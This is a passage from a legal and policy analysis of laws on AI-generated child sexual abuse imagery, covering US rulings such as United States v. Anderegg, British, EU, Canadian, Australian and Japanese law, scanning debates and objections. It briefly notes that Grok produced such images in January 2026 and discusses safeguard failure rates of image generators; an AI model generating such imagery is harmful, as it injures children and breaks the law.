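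According to a memo for the North Dakota Legislature, courts have consistently read federal law to prohibit such images. Federal appeals courts have also upheld the ban against free-speech challenges, for two different reasons. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit held that images with real children's faces on adult bodies are unprotected speech because they harm the children's reputation and emotional well-being. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), where a man had used pictures of his grandchildren. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit assumed that the image might be protected speech, since no child had taken part in a sexual act. It still upheld the charge because the government has a compelling interest in protecting the child shown and no less restrictive law would do so.

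The difference could matter in a future Supreme Court case. If altered images are outside the First Amendment, prosecutors need only show that a picture fits the definition. If they are protected speech that the government has a strong enough reason to ban, a defendant could argue that the reason does not apply to a picture nobody else has seen. The New Hampshire Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *State v. Zidel* (2008), when it overturned a conviction for possessing altered images of campers. No federal appeals court appears to have followed it, and survivors' fear of images they have never seen suggests that a picture in private hands can still harm the child.

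Someone who makes such images for use in court can still be liable for damages. Dean Boland, a lawyer who served as an expert witness for defendants, altered stock photographs of two children to show how hard it was to tell real images from fake ones. The children's families sued him, and in *Doe v. Boland* (2012) the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states upheld an award of $300,000, the statutory minimum of $150,000 for each child. The ruling suggests that a good purpose may not protect a researcher who tests an image generator on a real child's photograph.

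### United States v. Anderegg

The case against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, tested whether the obscenity offence was consistent with *Stanley*. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Instagram, reported to the CyberTipline that an account had sent images to a minor. Police traced the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. According to prosecutors, he ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop. They charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing at least one.

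The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and left the other three in place. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal. The court held the possession offence unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg, so the statute remains in force (*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026).

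Two concessions by the government shaped the outcome. It accepted that the images showed no actual child and could not be linked to one, so it could not rely on *Ferber*, *Osborne* or the cases on altered images. It also accepted that the possession charge rested solely on the defendant having the images at home.

Prosecutors then argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the case was about commerce. A federal crime usually needs some link to commerce between states, and they planned to prove that Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied, in the full opinion reproduced by LAW.co, that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. A link to commerce gives Congress the power to legislate, but prosecutors were still trying to punish possession at home.

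Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscenity involving adults, citing a sentence in *Williams* that mentions "obscene material involving adults". The judges read that sentence as referring to the usual distinction between obscenity and recordings of real children. They reasoned that *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on who was in them.

The remaining question was whether the government had a compelling reason to override the right, as the footnote in *Stanley* allows. The government gave four reasons, about grooming, normalisation, the market for real recordings and the difficulty of proof, all of which the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. It pointed out that the 1996 ban had covered images that were not obscene, while this offence covers only obscene ones. The judges thought the arguments still failed, because the Supreme Court had rejected them on their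 merits.

The Supreme Court had left room for better evidence of a link between such imagery and abuse. The appeals judges compared the government's brief with its 2001 brief and found that the government was repeating itself. They reviewed some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive. They acknowledged "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 ruling to current technology, but held that a lower court must follow it.

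The other charges stand because *Stanley* gives no right to distribute obscene material or give it to a child, though production is a harder question. The appeal concerned only possession, so the appeals court did not decide whether someone may make an obscene image at home and never share it. Under its reasoning, a person may keep such an image at home, but prosecutors can still charge him with making it. If a jury convicts Anderegg of production, he could raise that point on appeal.

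The ruling therefore protects fewer people than headlines about a right to AI child abuse images suggest. Someone who makes the images can be charged with production, and someone who downloads them can be charged with receipt. Both charges carry higher penalties than possession. Prosecutors in the three states lose most when police find wholly synthetic images on a device and cannot prove who made them or how they got there. They also lose the simpler possession charge as a bargaining tool, which matters because most American cases end in a guilty plea.

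Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a separate opinion that Judge Kolar joined and Judge Pryor did not. He argued that the Supreme Court's reasoning made sense in 2002 but that Thomas and O'Connor had foreseen the present difficulty. He cited NCMEC's testimony about the burden on investigators and a campaign group's warning that offenders may pass off pictures of real abuse as computer-made. He also argued, based on the CSAM found in LAION-5B, that the market for AI images might raise demand for recordings of abuse to train models on. Such a link would revive the reasoning in *Osborne*.

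The training-data argument is stronger for some models than for others. Companies that collect billions of pictures from the web do not pay for abuse recordings, and most try to filter them out. But offenders have trained models on recordings of particular victims, which requires having those recordings. Prosecutors who rely on the argument will have to show how the defendant's model was trained, which the government did not try to do in this case.

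### Which acts are federal crimes

The table shows how the federal statutes and rulings apply to each kind of image.

| Act | Wholly synthetic image | Altered image of a real child | New image of a known victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Crime if obscene | Crime if obscene or if the maker means to distribute it | Same as for an altered image |
| Sharing | Crime if obscene, or if offered as real | Crime | Crime |
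| Receiving | Crime if obscene | Crime | Crime |
| Private possession at home | Protected in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin after *Anderegg*; elsewhere prosecutors can charge it if obscene | Crime | Crime |

Prosecutors can readily charge a person who makes an altered image with possession as soon as the image exists, even if the person does not mean to share it. A person who makes new images of a known victim will often also have the original recordings, which are illegal to possess.

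The entries for wholly synthetic images leave out the PROTECT Act's ban on computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from real ones. The ban's text covers many wholly synthetic images, whether or not they are obscene, but a defendant who proves that no actual minor was involved has a defence, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban is constitutional. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to prefer the obscenity offence.

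An image can be criminal without showing nudity. govinfo's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography* includes a statement by Congress that one part of the definition of sexually explicit conduct is not limited to nude images. A service that blocks only nudity can therefore still produce illegal images.

### Whether the Supreme Court should revisit the 2002 ruling

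By early December 2026, no news outlet or legal commentator seems to have reported a petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review in *Anderegg*. The government had 90 days from the ruling to seek Supreme Court review. That period ended on 23 November, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argued on 10 November that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law for generative AI.

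The government may decide not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. It can still try Anderegg on three charges, and production and distribution each carry a minimum sentence of five years. The appeals courts also do not clearly disagree. The Eighth Circuit upheld the possession offence in *United States v. Buie* (2019), but the defendant there had challenged the whole statute, while Anderegg challenged only its use against material in his home. However, the Supreme Court takes a particular interest in rulings that stop the government from enforcing an act of Congress, and two judges have invited it to consider the subject.

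The argument for revisiting the 2002 ruling is that the facts have changed. The justices treated realistic computer imagery as largely hypothetical, and it is now common. They answered the market argument by predicting that makers would switch to safe substitutes, but the hotline figures show no fall in recordings of real abuse. Thomas's condition for a narrower ban, that prosecutors can no longer prove a child is real, is also closer to being met. The Supreme Court took account of how much the internet had changed in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

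The evidence for each of these points is weaker than it sounds. Recordings of real abuse might have increased even more without synthetic ones. Defendants have long claimed that their pictures are fake, but juries have rarely accepted this, and nobody has documented a wave of acquittals. AI-related reports, apart from Amazon's, were about 2 per cent of all CyberTipline reports in 2025. Research has not settled whether viewing the imagery leads to abuse. To change the Court's mind, the government needs the evidence it did not offer in *Anderegg*, such as a count of the cases that prosecutors dropped because they could not prove a child was real.

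Opponents also fear what a broader ban would cover. FIRE, a civil liberties group, argues that the 1996 act was so broad that the government could have used it to censor protected speech, and that people cannot solve online exploitation at the expense of other liberties. This is a good argument against bringing back the 1996 wording, which threatened films and paintings, but it is less persuasive against a ban limited to images that a viewer would take for photographs of real children. Thomas and O'Connor had roughly that kind of ban in mind.

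Overturning the 2002 ruling may not be necessary. Prosecutors can already charge people who make, share or receive obscene synthetic images, and the obstacle in *Anderegg* was the right to keep obscene material at home. The Supreme Court could limit *Stanley* by holding that realistic images of children are among the materials that its footnote left open. Prosecutors could then charge people for keeping obscene images of this kind at home, while images that are not obscene and the main protection for art and film would be unaffected.

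### State laws

States prosecute many of these cases under their own statutes. By August 2025, the campaign group Enough Abuse, whose list of state laws Lee cites, had counted 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM. These laws differ in what they require, so some would survive a court challenge better than others.

Some states ban altered images of identifiable children, and *Anderegg* does not affect those bans. Bans that cover any realistic image of an apparent minor, obscene or not, have been vulnerable to challenge since 2002. Under such a ban, a defendant can challenge a charge of making or sharing a wholly synthetic image, as well as a charge of possessing one.

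Other states have followed the federal approach by requiring obscenity. In 2024, Wisconsin and Illinois, both in the Seventh Circuit, passed laws against obscene images of a "purported child" that cover possessing or viewing them. Charges for making or sharing such images look secure, but a defendant who kept them at home can now cite a federal ruling from the same region. State judges do not have to follow a federal appeals court on a constitutional question, though many find its reasoning persuasive. Prosecutors in these two states would be wise to add another charge where the evidence allows it.

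Texas went further in 2025 and made it an offence to possess, view or promote obscene material that appears to show a child, whether the image is a photograph, a cartoon or AI-generated. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), a Texas news report, describes *Anderegg* as a potential constitutional test for that law. Texas is in a different federal circuit, so *Anderegg* does not bind its federal judges either. But *Stanley* concerned a state's ban on possessing obscenity at home, and it binds every court in the country. A man prosecuted under the Texas law only for a cartoon on his own computer would have an even simpler argument than Anderegg, because nobody could mistake the drawing for a real child.

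*A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Hayes, 2026) reports that an advocate is worried about the ruling's effect on investigations in Missouri. The immediate risk is small because Missouri is in the Eighth Circuit, where *Buie* still applies. The worry is more reasonable over a longer period, because defence lawyers everywhere can now cite the reasoning in *Anderegg*.

States also differ in how they treat children who make the images. A law written for adult offenders can make a 14-year-old who altered a classmate's photograph a felon. Many states give prosecutors and juvenile courts wide discretion over such cases, which lets them choose counselling where it is enough but may also leave two pupils who did the same thing facing very different consequences.

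### The Take It Down Act and pending bills

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers publication but not possession. It makes it a federal crime to use an online service to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. When the person is a minor, consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to humiliate, harass, degrade or abuse the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence in these cases is three years.

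The act does not cover making the image, but it makes threatening to publish it a crime, with up to 30 months in prison when the fake shows a minor. This applies to extortion cases in which the blackmailer never had a real picture. The ordinary child pornography statutes carry much heavier penalties for altered images, so the new offence is most useful for intimate pictures that do not meet their definition of child pornography, and for young offenders whom prosecutors do not want to expose to a five-year minimum sentence.

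Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Victims can request removal whether or not a prosecutor acts, but they must first know that the image exists. Free-speech groups object that the act does little to deter false requests and that companies facing a 48-hour deadline will tend to remove lawful images too. This objection is serious for adult material but much weaker for sexual images of children, which platforms have little reason to hesitate to remove. The act does not cover wholly synthetic images, because they show no identifiable person.

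Three other bills in Congress would expand victims' rights or increase offenders' penalties. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 during the scandal over Grok, would let people shown in sexual forgeries sue those who made or shared them. The STOP CSAM Act would make it easier for victims to sue companies that host or promote CSAM. The ENFORCE Act would bring the consequences of a conviction for obscene synthetic images, such as sex-offender registration, closer to those for recordings of real abuse. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

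## Law in the United Kingdom, the European Union and elsewhere

Keeping wholly synthetic images at home is protected under *Anderegg* in Illinois but carries up to five years in prison in England. Gullon-Scott points out that Britain has no real counterpart to the constitutional rules behind *Anderegg*. Countries elsewhere differ on whether wholly synthetic images are illegal, whether keeping them at home is a crime, whether the law covers the AI tool as well as the image, and whether companies must prevent or look for the material.

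The entries for Canada, Australia and Japan describe national law at the end of 2025.

| | Wholly synthetic image | Keeping one at home | The AI tool | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Illegal if it looks like a photograph; some drawings also illegal outside Scotland | Crime | New offence, not yet in force in late August 2026 | Platforms must reduce the risk and remove the material; some must match hashes and report |
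| European Union | Realistic images illegal, with optional national exemptions | States may exempt an image that its maker keeps private | Ban under the AI Act since 2 December 2026; criminal offence agreed but not adopted | May scan voluntarily until April 2028 |
| Canada | Illegal, including drawings | Crime, except for some self-made private material | No separate offence | Must report what they find |
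| Australia | Illegal, including drawings | Crime | No separate federal offence, but a regulator's standards bind AI services | Some must detect known images |
| Japan | Legal to make; distribution illegal if obscene | Legal | No separate offence | No general duty to search |

### British law on images

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime in England and Wales to take, make, share or show an indecent photograph of a child. Parliament extended the Act to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, long before generative models. A pseudo-photograph is an image, however made, that "appears to be a photograph". If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the court treats them as a child, even if some physical features look adult. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists.

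The maximum sentence is ten years for making or sharing an image and five years for possessing one. Since *R v Bowden* (2000), English courts have treated downloading a file as making a copy of it, so prosecutors can charge many viewers with the ten-year offence.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers images that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. Possessing a "prohibited image" carries up to three years in prison. The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either show one of a list of sexual acts or focus on a child's genitals or anal region. This offence does not extend to Scotland. British officials expect most AI-generated images to count as pseudo-photographs and a few as prohibited images, according to their factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

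Courts can therefore punish the makers of synthetic CSAM under existing law. Hugh Nelson, who made abuse imagery from photographs of real children, was sentenced to 18 years in prison in October 2024. He had also encouraged other people to rape children, so his case is a poor guide to the usual sentence for images alone.

The 2026 act also lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect the devices hold CSAM. A scan takes about 15 seconds and detects only files in the police database of known images. In trials, 70 per cent of the 44 devices officers examined with consent yielded useful intelligence. Officers had presumably approached people they already had some reason to suspect, so the rate would be far lower among ordinary travellers.

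### British offences aimed at tools and manuals

Before the 2026 act, possessing an AI model built to produce abuse imagery was not in itself an offence. The factsheet describes a web page that linked to models reproducing the likenesses of 128 named victims. Offenders also sell such models to each other at a considerable profit.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating abuse images, or possessing, supplying or offering such a thing. The word covers programs, electronic information and services, so it includes a website that runs an AI model for its customers. The maximum sentence is five years. A director who agrees to a company's offence is also guilty, and British companies can commit the offence abroad.

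Someone charged with possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. The act also protects the intelligence agencies, Ofcom and people investigating crime. A site that stores its users' files is not liable for an abuse-image generator among them if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out.

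It is less clear how specialised a tool must be. According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse imagery and will not criminalise AI developers. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who had proposed a wider offence, complained in the House of Lords in March 2026 that ministers had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for this purpose (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The enacted section does not contain the word "exclusively", so prosecutors could probably apply it to a tool with other uses if they proved that someone had adapted the tool to make abuse imagery. A general image generator with weak safeguards is very unlikely to qualify.

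Most nudification tools work on pictures of adults as well as children, so they may not meet this test. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, separately makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for producing fake intimate images. Police have had guidance on these offences since 15 October 2026, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

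The older law on "paedophile manuals" had a similar gap. Since 2015 it has been a crime, with a maximum sentence of three years, to possess written guidance on sexually abusing children, but the definition left out guidance on making pseudo-photographs or prohibited images. The offence therefore did not cover guides to making abuse imagery with AI, which the IWF had been finding since 2023. Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the offence to these guides and creates a matching offence for Scotland. Another new offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who run, maintain or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse.

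The act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the offences on abuse-image generators, manuals and online services still had no start date. The start date for the generator offence is set by the British government for England and Wales, by Scottish ministers for Scotland, and by the Department of Justice for Northern Ireland. The same file could therefore be illegal in England for a time while still lawful in Scotland. The Scottish offence is also narrower, because it covers only tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs, not drawings.

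### British duties on companies

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services on which users share content must assess and reduce the risk of illegal material and remove any they find. According to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*, regulations made in 2026 also require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency and report any child sexual exploitation content they detect that has not already been reported.

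In November 2026 Ofcom extended its hash-matching requirements to more sites, including pornography services (IWF, *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*). The government said platforms would also have to remove users as soon as they shared child sexual abuse material (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) describes the measures as proposals, perhaps because Ofcom's codes must go before Parliament before they take effect.

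Hash matching does not catch newly generated images, so preventing them is up to the services that run the models. Parliament did not have those services in mind when it wrote the 2023 act, which covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. The act may not cover a chatbot that generates an image for one user.

Kidron tried to change this in March 2026. Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), would have required every provider of an online service, including a generative model, to assess how likely people were to use it to create abuse images. A provider already regulated under the 2023 act would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom, and would then have had to agree on steps to reduce it.

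The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act, create a rival enforcement route and cause legal uncertainty. He offered a government amendment on chatbots instead, and pointed to the new scheme for authorised testing. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did a poor one. Kidron answered that Parliament routinely creates a duty and leaves the details to Ofcom and the government. She also said that officials could not confirm to her that the government's amendment would cover generative models other than chatbots. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121.

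Lord Davies's questions were reasonable, but they apply equally to the risk assessments that platforms already carry out under the 2023 act, where Ofcom answers them with guidance. The argument against duplication was stronger, provided that ministers extended the existing act.

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since April, now lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate AI content, which is wider than the chatbots-only policy that Kidron described. Ministers could require these services to assess risks, reduce them and report abuse material, and could give Ofcom the power to fine them. The section places no duties on AI companies until ministers make regulations. Ministers must give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations before then. The regulations would not apply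 to a model running on someone's own computer, because that is not an internet service.

### European criminal law

The EU sets minimum criminal rules through directives, which member states write into their own law. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse defines child pornography to include "realistic images" of a child, whether or not the child exists. States must set maximum sentences of at least one year for possession, two for distribution and three for production.

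The directive contains an exemption that matters much more now than it did in 2011. A state may choose not to punish someone who makes a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, provided that no pornographic material involving a real child was used to produce it and there is no risk that it will spread. The first condition is hard to apply to generative models. Someone using a model trained on a web collection such as LAION-5B cannot know whether the training data included abuse images. A court could refuse the exemption for that reason, or it could hold that the training happened long before and had nothing to do with producing this picture.

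The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in 2024. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), the new rules cover AI-generated CSAM, deepfakes and AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM, and add offences on sexual extortion and livestreamed abuse. A parliamentary committee voted on the deal in November, but as of 2 December the EU had not formally adopted it. After adoption, member states will need time to change their own laws.

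During the negotiations, the IWF and other child protection groups campaigned against any exemption for personal use. They have a good practical argument, since police usually find images on private devices and can rarely prove what the owner meant to do with them. Until the new directive replaces the old one, any state can still use the 2011 exemption.

### The ban in the AI Act

The EU moved faster on companies that provide AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban, in Article 5(1)(bb), has applied since 2 December 2026. It binds companies in all 27 member states without national legislation, as well as companies elsewhere that offer their systems in the EU. It uses the 2011 directive's definition of child pornography, so it covers realistic images of children who do not exist.

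A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to generate or manipulate CSAM. A provider of an ordinary image generator can also break it if CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that what counts as foreseeable depends on the system's design, training, capabilities and features. The safeguards must reliably prevent such output and correct misuse that the provider has seen or heard about.

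The words "reproducible" and "reliably" will probably cause the most argument. Suppose a service blocks 9,999 of every 10,000 prohibited requests. One user who tries a few times will almost certainly fail, so the output hardly looks reproducible. But a million such requests in a year would produce about 100 illegal images. Radel-Cormann's account of the conditions includes no acceptable failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to settle one. A service that makes such images at an ordinary user's plain request is a much easier case. Grok's output in January 2026 would have been an obvious test, but it came almost a year before the rule applies.

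The ban does not cover results that a model can produce only after significant technical modification. If regulators count a short round of extra training as significant, a developer could comply with the ban and still publish an open-weight model that others could easily adapt to make abuse imagery.

The ban also covers users who set out to generate CSAM, but it may do little about private users. The AI Act's general definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes anyone using a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If that definition applies here, prosecutors will still need ordinary criminal law to prosecute them.

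Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts, which is €140,000 for an operator with a turnover of €2 million. Many nudification services are presumably small, and their owners may regard such a fine as a business cost. The new directive should deter them more, because it would require member states to make their conduct a crime.

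National law can provide a "without right" defence to the ban, which may cover criminal investigations, medical or scientific work and authorised testing of AI systems. A developer could therefore be allowed to test its model for CSAM in one member state but not in another.

### The dispute over scanning

EU legislators have found it much harder to agree on what platforms must look for. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail as well as telephone companies. Without an exception, a company that voluntarily scanned private messages for CSAM would risk breaking the law. Legislators passed a temporary exception in 2021, extended it until April 2026, let it lapse, and reinstated it that summer. According to INHOPE, it now runs until 3 April 2028.

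Supporters of scanning cite the period before the 2021 exception, when Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU and NCMEC's reports concerning EU users fell by 58 per cent in 18 weeks. The fall is strong evidence that scanning produces reports, but weaker evidence that it protects children, since many reports concern old images or contain too little information for police to use.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that went further. The proposal, which critics call "chat control", would have let authorities order companies to detect known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming, including on services with end-to-end encryption. The EU's data protection authorities warned that this could lead to general and indiscriminate scanning of almost everybody's messages.

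Legislators largely conceded this point. In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that detection orders should apply only to people or groups under reasonable suspicion, and never to end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory detection altogether. It proposed making voluntary scanning permanent and requiring companies to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services. Negotiations were continuing in December 2026.

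As with scanning on phones, the compromise is easiest to defend for known images, but synthetic imagery increases the need for classifiers, which are more intrusive. The AI Act's ban avoids this conflict because an image generator can check its own output without reading anyone's messages.

### Treaties and their opt-outs

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up two treaties that set minimum rules for a wider group of countries. The Budapest Convention of 2001 deals with cybercrime and the Lanzarote Convention of 2007 with the sexual abuse of children. In June 2026 the committees that oversee them adopted a joint statement on AI-generated material, which INHOPE's *Council of EU Committees Affirm* (2026) summarises. The committees confirmed that both treaties already cover realistic AI-generated images, including images of children who do not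 exist, because the treaties' wording does not depend on the technology used.

The statement helps prosecutors in countries whose laws follow the treaties closely, but it does not remove the opt-outs. Under the Lanzarote Convention, a state may exempt the production and possession of images of a non-existent child, but not their distribution. The Budapest Convention lets a state leave realistic images out of its definition altogether. The United States, for example, accepted that part only as far as its constitution allows. The two committees urged states to review reservations that limit prosecutions over AI-generated material, but each government decides whether to withdraw its reservations.

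These differences affect cross-border investigations. Most Operation Cumberland suspects lived outside Denmark, and police usually cannot search a home over conduct that is legal in their own country, even with clear evidence from abroad.

### Canada, Australia and Japan

Canada's Criminal Code covers any visual representation of a person who "is depicted as being" under 18 in explicit sexual activity, so it applies to both AI-generated images and drawings. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for their own use. The justices had diaries and sketches in mind. It is doubtful that a picture produced by a company's model counts as created "alone", and a hosted service may keep its own copy. The argument for the exception is stronger for someone who runs a model at home.

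Canadian courts readily applied the law to altered images. In 2023 a Quebec judge sentenced Steven Larouche to more than three years in prison for making synthetic videos that put children's faces into existing abuse recordings, and to a further term for a large collection of real CSAM.

Australian federal law covers material that shows a person, or a representation of a person, who appears to be under 18, if reasonable people would find it offensive. In 2008 a court in New South Wales upheld a conviction over sexual drawings of children from *The Simpsons*. In March 2024 a Tasmanian man received a two-year sentence for offences that included possessing AI-generated material. Since December 2024, enforceable standards issued by Australia's online safety regulator have applied to high-risk image generators and to sites that distribute AI models. British law mostly applies to these suppliers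 only through the criminal courts.

Japan is the most permissive toward invented images. Its child pornography law covers only images of real children, and possessing such images has been a crime only since a 2014 reform, with a maximum sentence of one year. Wholly synthetic images fall outside that law, though distributing explicit ones can break Japan's separate obscenity law. Altered images can be illegal, and in 2020 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from old photographs of real girls, even though the girls had grown up by then.

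### Objections and replies

Artists and publishers object that a ban on drawings punishes imagination. Japanese legislators accepted this in 2014 and left manga and animation out of the reform. British legislators responded by defining the banned images narrowly, so that a drawing must meet every part of the test, and by excluding films approved by the official classification body. The EU took a middle course by concentrating on realistic images. That seems the most defensible line, because a cartoon shows no real child and will not lead police to search for one. However, a cartoon of a recognisable classmate can also humiliate her, and a rule based only on realism would not cover it.

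Teenagers raise the same difficulty in England as in the American states, since a pupil who makes a sexual picture of a classmate commits an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. But the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution, and police can record the crime without taking formal action where that serves the public interest. Germany shows the risk of removing such discretion. In 2021 it raised the minimum sentence for possessing or sharing CSAM to one year, so prosecutors could no longer drop minor cases. They had to pursue teenagers, as well as parents and teachers who had forwarded an image to warn others. Legislators lowered the minimum again in 2024.

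Some laws exempt teenagers who make and keep pictures of themselves or each other by agreement, but these exemptions do not protect someone who alters a classmate's photograph, because the classmate has not agreed. The new British offences on tools should catch few pupils, because the nudification offence applies to people who make or supply the tools, and the offence of possessing a generator applies only if the generator was made or adapted to produce abuse images.

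The hardest objection to answer is that a wholly synthetic image has no victim. British officials respond in their *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet that AI-generated CSAM often features real children, that offenders use it for grooming and blackmail, that it normalises abuse, and that the extra volume could make real victims harder to identify. The points about real children and blackmail justify banning altered images of real children, which few people oppose, but not punishing someone for keeping a picture of an invented child. The case for that rests on normalisation, which research has not established, and on the burden on police, which is real but has so far been small.

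When the UK government consulted in 2007 on banning non-photographic images of child sexual abuse, it conceded that it knew of no research linking them to offences against children. It relied instead on the view of police and child welfare groups that the images reinforced harmful attitudes. In *Sharpe*, Canada's Supreme Court similarly held that Parliament needed only a reasoned apprehension of harm, not scientific proof. American courts require much stronger evidence before they allow a ban on speech, which is the main reason the same research supports a conviction in Toronto but failed to support one in Wisconsin.
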